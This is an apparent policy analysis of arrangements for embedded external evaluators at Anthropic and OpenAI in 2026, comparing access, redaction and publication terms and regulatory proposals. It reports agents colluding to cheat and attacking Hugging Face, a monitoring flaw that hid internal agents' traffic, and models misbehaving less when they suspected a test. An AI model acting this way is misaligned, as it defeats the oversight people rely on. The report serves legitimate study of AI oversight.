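Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the accord, argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. It gives three reasons why such testing falls short, all of which others had raised before.

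One argument for embedding evaluators in the companies is that a model can do serious harm before anybody outside the company uses it. It might start a rogue deployment inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in separate test environments used a message board to cheat on their task together, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. An embedded evaluator might have noticed this too, but OpenAI's own staff missed several chances to spot what was going on. The case for embedding therefore also has to assume that an outsider would have taken the warning more seriously.

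Risk also depends on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where its agents run and what staff do when an alarm goes off. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found a flaw in it. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) caused the system to misclassify the traffic of internal agents, which made them much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

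Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, describes an experiment that measured its effect on OpenAI's o3. When the experimenters removed passages from o3's written reasoning in which it speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore made o3 misbehave less, and in the first comparison this hid nearly half of the misbehaviour.

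Outsiders who can only send a model messages and read its replies cannot run this experiment. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo and AVERI conclude that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

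This is an argument for deeper access, which a company could in principle provide remotely by letting an evaluator inspect a model's internals over a secure connection. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, would still rather have the evaluator on site. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to steal the model or remove its safety controls. On site, the company can instead give the evaluator one of its own computers in a locked room. A copy of the company's systems built for remote testers would also go out of date quickly, and the testers would struggle to tell whether it was accurate. Evaluators on site can ask the engineer who built the system and follow up an odd answer the same day.

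Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives the company's own reason for supporting outside evaluators. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, would help competitors. Evaluators can see this information and vouch for what it shows. Apollo has made a similar argument about training records, which an outsider could use to confirm a developer's claim without revealing anything else.

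The first large trial of vouching came within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, since METR had seen the evidence and had no product to sell. But they could not check METR's reasoning themselves, so the value of vouching is limited by the evaluator's reputation.

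Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders ever could. But it also argues that studying how scheming emerges takes skills that building a product doesn't, and that a group working with several developers can collect those skills in one place. Most of this benefit disappears if only one or two companies give the group access.

Charnock and colleagues say that embedding evaluators takes up a company's staff time and risks leaked secrets and embarrassing or legally awkward discoveries. They think companies can manage the risk of leaks with vetting, supervised access and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. An evaluator under those terms might even be a smaller risk than an employee, who can often go straight to a rival. Embarrassment is harder to avoid because the evaluator's job is to find problems. They weigh these drawbacks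 against the harm an undetected fault could do. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

They also point out that on-site inspection is ordinary in nuclear power and meat production as well as banking. But the American precedents they cite rest on federal law, which makes them better support for compulsory inspection than for voluntary inspection.

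Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is now one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. But it warned in its September principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Letting the industry police itself

Eleven days before the accord, an unnamed White House official gave the government's side in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The official argued that the companies know more about AI than anyone else and understand what they are expected to do under the administration's existing voluntary framework. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that if they think the situation is so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

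The claim about expertise is serious. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' own association, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. It considers outsiders most useful in specialised or classified fields, where a company may lack data or expertise. Apollo's concession about training runs also supports the claim.

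Others have long argued against regulating a technology that nobody understands well yet. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, favours regulation but presents this argument fairly. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei writes that a law passed in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency rules at the time.

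The official's claim about throttling is weaker. Any one company can slow down whenever it likes, but if its competitors don't, it falls behind and the technology arrives at nearly the same time anyway. The official told the companies to reach a consensus, adding that they "haven't agreed on anything". But Amodei wrote in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is presumably part of the difficulty, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. The companies would then need the government's help to reach the consensus the official asked for.

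That week, Elon Musk suggested that laboratories in the United States and China review each other's models. Competitors are the only outsiders with comparable skill and computing power, and they have a strong incentive to find faults. Nobody would need to build a new profession of evaluators first. But a reviewer who learns enough to judge a model may also learn how to copy it. Two companies that review each other could also exaggerate each other's faults or quietly agree to be lenient. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce, and including China makes it harder still. Musk doesn't seem to regard peer review as a substitute for other outside reviewers, since Charnock and colleagues count him among the executives who have signalled general support for embedded assessment. A former Trump adviser proposed bringing in John Carmack, a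 celebrated programmer, which would add plenty of expertise but only from one person.

Large commercial auditors are a more practical option. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups have too many ties to the leading AI companies, though METR, for one, disputes this. A big consulting firm has more clients and many more staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, now part of Accenture, will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how people use the models in practice because it helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries.

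Commercial testers also criticise existing evaluations. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many of them take a "performance-only view of the world" and leave out how often a model writes code with security holes, or how much its answers vary. Syphard's firm sells evaluations, so he has something to gain from this criticism, but a bank or a hospital would certainly want to know both. Curi attributes the problem partly to marketing, because some tests began as a way to advertise new models' skill at coding and mathematics.

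However, a business buying a model wants to know whether it is reliable, and has little reason to pay for a study of whether the model would tamper with its successor's training. If paying customers decide what gets tested, the rarest and worst outcomes may get the least attention. The Accenture agreement avoids some of this by including alignment, and its evaluators will be embedded, so it partly resembles the arrangements Apollo wants. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

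### Making the checks compulsory

Henry Papadatos, who runs the organisation SaferAI, doesn't think voluntary schemes are sufficient. Just after OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting incidents, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases, he told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but rested only on their goodwill. A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can withdraw it in a difficult year, when outsiders would be most useful.

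Charnock and colleagues, who argue for embedding, found a related problem with voluntary inspection. A company that volunteers risks bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, because a court might order disclosure of the evaluator's findings. A company that stays out has no findings to disclose. A voluntary scheme can therefore penalise the more careful companies, which may discourage companies from joining or from granting much access.

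Amodei's June essay is the most prominent call from inside the industry for mandatory testing. He thinks the argument for waiting no longer holds, because Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks showed that the risks were no longer hypothetical. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests and which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He would require a qualified third party to test models above a certain size in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

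Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, sets out the details. The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's full risk report, test its most capable models and ask the company questions. It would then publish a review and state in it whether it disagreed with the company's overall judgement of the risk.

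On the power to block a release, the framework is more tentative than the essay. It offers governments a range of options and suggests that they might start with a lighter one. In the main option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The company has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
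4. The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might make the agency go to court first, and might forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. This partly answers Hayek's objection, because the agency would not need to know more about a model than the company does. But it also makes the evaluator's opinion very important, because the agency has no grounds to act if the evaluator is lenient and the paperwork is in order.

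Companies would therefore have a strong reason to look for lenient evaluators, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. An evaluator would have less reason to please a company that could not choose to hire it again. Random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified evaluators, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

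The thresholds in Anthropic's proposal exempt small developers altogether, which weakens the suspicion that the company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. That suspicion may arise because Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market flotation in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's proposal is also stricter than the one its main competitor, OpenAI, had published eight days earlier. The decisive difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, is that OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a deployment. The commentary adds that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to function has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers.

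The June proposal has a gap that became visible only in July. Its risk reports would cover models in use inside the company, but its strongest remedies concern deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, so a ban on releasing the model would not have stopped them. The evaluator also would not have had unrestricted access to the company's systems. In his September essay, Amodei partly fills the gap by calling on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

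Not all the other companies want compulsory audits, or at least not separate ones required by each state. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a split in September that involved annual third-party safety audits. One letter in the dispute warned that "fragmented oversight" across the country would have bad results. Dealing with fifty sets of auditors would waste a lot of a company's time, but that is at least as much a reason for a national law as for no law.

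### Alfour's case against evaluations

Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes much further than Papadatos. Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and he thinks outside evaluation may do more harm than good. When Apollo explained how its work would reduce risk, it assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after worrying results. Alfour says no such regulations exist and that, as far as he knows, no external evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. He thinks a warning that nobody has to act on is not worth much, and that the effort spent producing it could have gone into campaigning for a law.

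His other main argument is that the companies should have to show their work is safe before they continue, because experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Relying on evaluators reverses the burden of proof, since a company carries on unless somebody else demonstrates a danger. The Torchbearer Community, a group that Alfour co-founded, compares AI with drugs and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before they sell anything. An evaluator can't supply that demonstration, and Alfour quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its goal is not to designate any system as "safe".

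One reader who replied to Alfour pointed out that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had often helped bring such laws about. Another argued that a law is easier to pass when people who can carry it out are already at work, since legislators then only have to make cooperation compulsory. The history of American drug regulation supports this to some extent. Manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a disaster caused public outrage. By then, earlier laws had already built up an agency to regulate drugs. By this argument, evaluators are preparing the way for future laws, and the Hugging Face attack may be remembered as one of the events that helped get them passed.

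One reader thought Alfour overstated his case but added an argument for it. Even if it's accurate to tell a politician that a model can't *yet* cause a catastrophe, doing so may leave the politician too relaxed about the next model.

Alfour's claim that no law demands audits is now too strong. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. But Apollo's plan assumed more than a duty to have an audit, and Alfour's harder question is who must do what when the audit goes badly. His burden-of-proof argument is more difficult to apply because nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a strict version would stop development altogether. Alfour would accept that, since he favours a ban on superintelligence, but the argument will not persuade people who don't favour a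 ban.

### Where the views part

The access an outsider needs depends on what the outsider is supposed to find out. An auditor checking that a company follows its own procedures needs only documents and interviews, while answering Apollo's questions about training requires checkpoints and training records. Anthropic's June framework falls in between, with access to the full risk report and the best models, and a right to ask questions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has endorsed embedding and set out minimum conditions for it. Companies that accept the principle can still disagree with evaluators about how much access to give. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November pilot, in which access depends on what each assessment needs, falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised.

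Evaluators with better access can still run poor tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that outside evaluators lack the time and model access to test rigorously. The harm a poor test does depends on the arrangement. When a company polices itself, the people who wrote the test may be the only ones able to see its faults. An embedded evaluator can partly make up for a bad test by reading records of what the model did. Errors do more harm in a compulsory system, because a false alarm could hold up a harmless product for months and a mistaken pass would carry the government's authority.

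Some White House officials and Alfour, who have little else in common, think the safety groups are too close to the AI companies. The officials look to other businesses for an alternative, while Alfour wants evaluators who have no friends at the companies they judge and won't later work for them. Anthropic proposes changing who pays evaluators and who chooses them, through pooled funding and random assignment. None of these remedies is complete. A consulting firm that earns money from helping clients adopt AI has its own reasons to want AI companies to do well, and an evaluator with no connection to the industry may not know enough to catch a subtle fault.

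The views differ most on what should happen after an evaluator finds a problem. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's newest model repeatedly disabled its monitors during training. If the industry polices itself, the company's managers decide what to do, with a board committee watching them if the company keeps to the accord. If the evaluator is embedded and has the right to publish, the public may also learn of the finding, and the managers will have to explain themselves. Under Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could seek to keep the model off the market, though not necessarily to stop the company from using it internally. Alfour would say that the company should have shown the training run was safe before starting it.

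## What evaluators may see and publish

The accord left each company and evaluator to agree by contract what the evaluator may look at and what it may tell the public. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had seven such arrangements with six organisations, since METR works with both companies.

The table compares their main terms. A redaction is a cut that the company makes, or asks for, before an evaluator publishes its report.

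| Evaluator and company | Team and period | What the evaluator may see | What the company may redact | Can the company block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, minus a few listed categories | Predefined kinds of sensitive information, as judged by Anthropic | No |
| SecureBio with Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Material that Anthropic selects for the review | Anthropic held redaction rights over SecureBio's previous review | Yes, Anthropic must approve it |
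| Accenture (Faculty) with Anthropic | Partnership announced in September 2026 | Less than METR's team | Accenture has weaker publication rights than METR | Probably |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring data; approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not the reports as a whole, but it can hold back employees' statements that Apollo can't confirm |
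| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, for monitoring and debugging training | Confidential information | Goodfire plans to publish findings as it goes |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information | METR may publish after redaction |
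| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, for results on models used only inside OpenAI |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives an outsider the broadest view of the seven. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, workspace and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. These conversations could be as useful as the computers, because the six may learn of records they wouldn't otherwise know to ask for.

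Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information that it listed in advance, including customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and the architecture of its models (the design of the networks). Its reasons for withholding the architecture are that METR also works with other companies, so a leak would be a serious risk, and that the design usually matters little to a risk assessment. Anthropic can approve an exception when it does matter. This seems reasonable for most of METR's questions. It would be less reasonable if a new design let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because METR would then need to know about the design to judge how well Anthropic could monitor the models.

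The contract also restricts what the six-person team can share with the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but limits how much the team can consult colleagues about its findings.

METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risk level, incidents and how its safeguards work in practice, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require cuts only in categories fixed beforehand, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly that Anthropic removed something and whether the removal seemed justified, without revealing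 what it was. This would make it hard for Anthropic to withhold evidence unnoticed.

These terms don't cover everything METR publishes about Anthropic. METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but Anthropic had commissioned it earlier and kept the right to veto it or cut any part, though it made no cuts. For the assessment of 5 November, METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and Anthropic redacted heavily. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so this right is far wider than the short list of categories announced in October. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. At least three different sets of terms can apply to METR's work at Anthropic, so readers can't assume that one report's terms apply to another.

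Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what information an evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve the result before publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval, and may comment on whether any redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier because it has employee-like access, but its publication rights are the same as the middle tier's.

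SecureBio has the lowest tier of access, according to Begeek. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For an earlier review with this kind of access, published in July, SecureBio received the unedited February report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. An expert can learn a lot from that much material, but SecureBio depended on Anthropic to supply the right documents, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access after the current review.

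Accenture's position is less clear. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it described embedded evaluators as people who observe models during training and speak directly to employees. But in October it said that all its partners other than METR were at an early stage, with less information and weaker publication rights than METR. Since the middle tier has the same publication rights as METR, Accenture is presumably in the lowest tier for now. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators in the top tier, each publishing its own analysis.

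### OpenAI's principles and agreements

OpenAI published its principles before its agreements. Its document of 22 September, by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, sets out four areas to assess and seven principles for assessing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that much of the document is based on the "safety case", a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or using it internally. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must state its assumptions, uncertainties and any remaining risk.

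OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of these safety cases, according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. OpenAI also wants outsiders to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works, and to test how agents behave around access controls under realistic conditions.

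Under these principles, a company gets time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and may request redactions. Security researchers commonly give software makers the same chance, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The argument for delay is weaker when a finding is of little use to attackers. If an assessor found that a model had deceived OpenAI's staff during training, a long delay would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

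The agreements of 16 November follow the same design. Assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. Terms quoted by Mowshowitz let METR search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run by sampling checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the output of the monitors that look for misbehaviour. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitors.

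Goodfire will use its own software to examine what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of its findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes it as extra help with interpretability. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is not well placed to judge a training run for the public if it helped to repair that run.

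Transluce has set out its terms most fully. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They may run some of their own tests on the models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse few requests, because a long list of refusals would look bad.

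Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about it. This is the most serious restriction on Transluce, because the risks from such models are one reason advocates want embedded evaluators. The findings will still reach people outside OpenAI's management, since Transluce will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

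### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover its claim about training, and the other its claims about tests, internal use and detection. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule depends on OpenAI's reason for the request, and the same passage can be both embarrassing and confidential. Suppose Apollo found a training exercise that rewarded a model for evading a control. Describing the exercise would embarrass OpenAI, but it would also tell competitors something about how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI could honestly cite confidentiality. Apollo could then keep its conclusion, explain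 that OpenAI had removed the evidence, and say how much harder this made the conclusion for readers to check.

Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down their work. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it without permission. If they don't, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it may not publish the account.

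A sensible reason for such a rule is that employees misremember things, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a published accusation. An attestation also makes OpenAI answerable for the statement if it turns out to be false. Financial auditors ask a company's managers for written confirmations partly for this reason. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence it can least predict. Apollo can avoid that control by confirming a statement independently, but only if OpenAI has given it access to the relevant records. Narrow access therefore limits what Apollo may publish as well as what it may see.

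OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they can't discuss anything substantive until OpenAI has been brought in. An employee with a worrying story about their own manager may well choose not to tell Apollo under that rule.

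Apollo Research treats its right to explain all these conditions publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement. That right allowed outsiders to criticise the terms within days of the announcement.

### Altman's promise

Critics said OpenAI had offered much less than the employee-like access Altman promised on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. "Imagine being an 'employee'", she said, with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to.

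People often mention a problem to each other long before anyone writes a report about it. An evaluator who could read the company's Slack messages would have a better chance of noticing early warnings, such as those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

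Apollo and Transluce have unusually deep access. Few outsiders have ever been able to examine checkpoints and monitoring records from a leading company's largest training run. Ordinary employees of a big company can't read everything either, but an employee who notices something odd can usually ask the person who built it and follow the matter into another team's work. Apollo and Transluce need OpenAI's permission to do that.

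The evaluators' own descriptions of their access support the critics. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo Research calls its terms "scoped rules of access". On the day of the accord, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. By that standard, its pilot moves towards meaningful testing but falls short of it.

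OpenAI's terms are also hard to reconcile with its own principles. The September document said that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed". If OpenAI decides in advance which records each evaluation needs, assessors will mostly find problems where OpenAI already thought they might be. This affects METR's assessment least, because METR sets its own priorities within the training run, although OpenAI chose the run.

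As of early December, Altman has not kept his promise, though he never gave a date for it. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access for a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds the claim about the accord plausible and credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to, but he suspects that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment. The terms of the 2027 assessment will be the first good evidence of whether he is right.

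### The dismissed researchers

In early October it became known that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, which they deny. NPR reports that they later said they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Someone in that position has to explain the company's systems to outsiders and judge, often mid-conversation, how much they need to know. If the company and the employee later disagree about what the employee should have shared, the employee has far more to lose.

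After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September message "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing in general.

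OpenAI's position on candour has to be inferred mostly from its rules. Employees may talk to evaluators, but the company wants to approve who does so and to confirm what they say before it is published. This could make some conversations easier, because an engineer on the approved list knows that talking to Apollo is allowed, but it does little for anyone else. Whatever the three researchers did or didn't share, their colleagues now know that a dispute over information given to an evaluator can end in dismissal, and cautious people will probably say less. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues encourages candour, although no public dispute has yet tested it.

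### The Forum's five conditions

The dispute over Altman's words is partly about what "employee-like" means. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had already provided a more precise standard. This open letter, which more than 100 people signed on 18 September, lists five conditions for credible work by embedded evaluators. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as people who work for evaluators. None of the seven arrangements clearly meets all five conditions.

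The letter's independence condition rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant business with those companies. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings and requires full editorial control. Transluce does well by these standards. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it controls its own report apart from the agreed restrictions. SecureBio falls short on editorial control because Anthropic can refuse to let it publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which the letter allows as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. Goodfire is a doubtful case because its work is so close to a commercial service for OpenAI.

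The signatories also want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI has four organisations at the top tier and Anthropic has one. But all four are working on alignment, monitoring and related safeguards, so OpenAI's first phase leaves out subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in that subject, but hasn't embedded it.

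The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. METR's October terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this standard. The right to cut "any non-public information" is much too broad. Anthropic had that right in November, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a similar term. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also much too broad. Apollo's attestation rule goes further than the letter allows too, because it restricts statements based on who made them, even when they contain no secret worth protecting. The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with a company's board, so Transluce's direct line to the Safety and Security Committee is a real strength.

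Protection against retaliation is harder to assess until an evaluator publishes findings that damage a company. The letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after a dispute. Transluce charged no fee, so OpenAI can't retaliate by withholding one. But Transluce's larger assessment in 2027 depends on an agreement that the two sides haven't finished, and OpenAI could respond to a harsh report by letting the talks stall. Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR and other non-profits would pay for some embedded work themselves. This would remove one means of pressure, though Anthropic would still control access.

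The two companies differ most clearly on the letter's access condition. The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and physical spaces that senior employees have when they carry out comparable risk assessments, and to have candid one-on-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. METR's team at Anthropic has nearly this level of access, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. None of the OpenAI agreements comes as close to meeting the condition, and SecureBio's reviews were never intended to meet it.

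Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement that falls short of it. Transluce may have had good reason to accept, since an evaluator that waited for ideal terms might wait a long time and learn nothing meanwhile. It has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for minimum conditions in third-party evaluations, so readers of its report can see how far short the agreement fell. Still, when a respected evaluator accepts weak terms, other companies can cite them as normal.

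### The other four signatories

Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made the same commitment in the accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the seven arrangements compared here all belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. The open letter cites posts by Musk and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the calls for embedding that encouraged its signatories. It also cites one by Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, did not sign the accord, but none from Meta or Nvidia. A post supporting embedding does not commit a company to any terms on redactions or vetoes.

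Google and Meta have some experience with outside evaluators, because both let METR study their internal AI agents in the February and March pilot. Nvidia's case is less straightforward because it is best known for making chips, and the arrangements so far all concern developers of frontier models.

Any of the four could borrow its terms from Anthropic or OpenAI, and would have an obvious reason to choose whichever terms conceded less. Governments could narrow that choice. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

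## What evaluators have found with inside access

Most of what outsiders have learned inside frontier AI companies comes from METR, because the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November are still at an early stage. In 2026, METR's staff studied AI agents at four companies, checked Anthropic's written arguments about risk, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

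### Means, motive and opportunity

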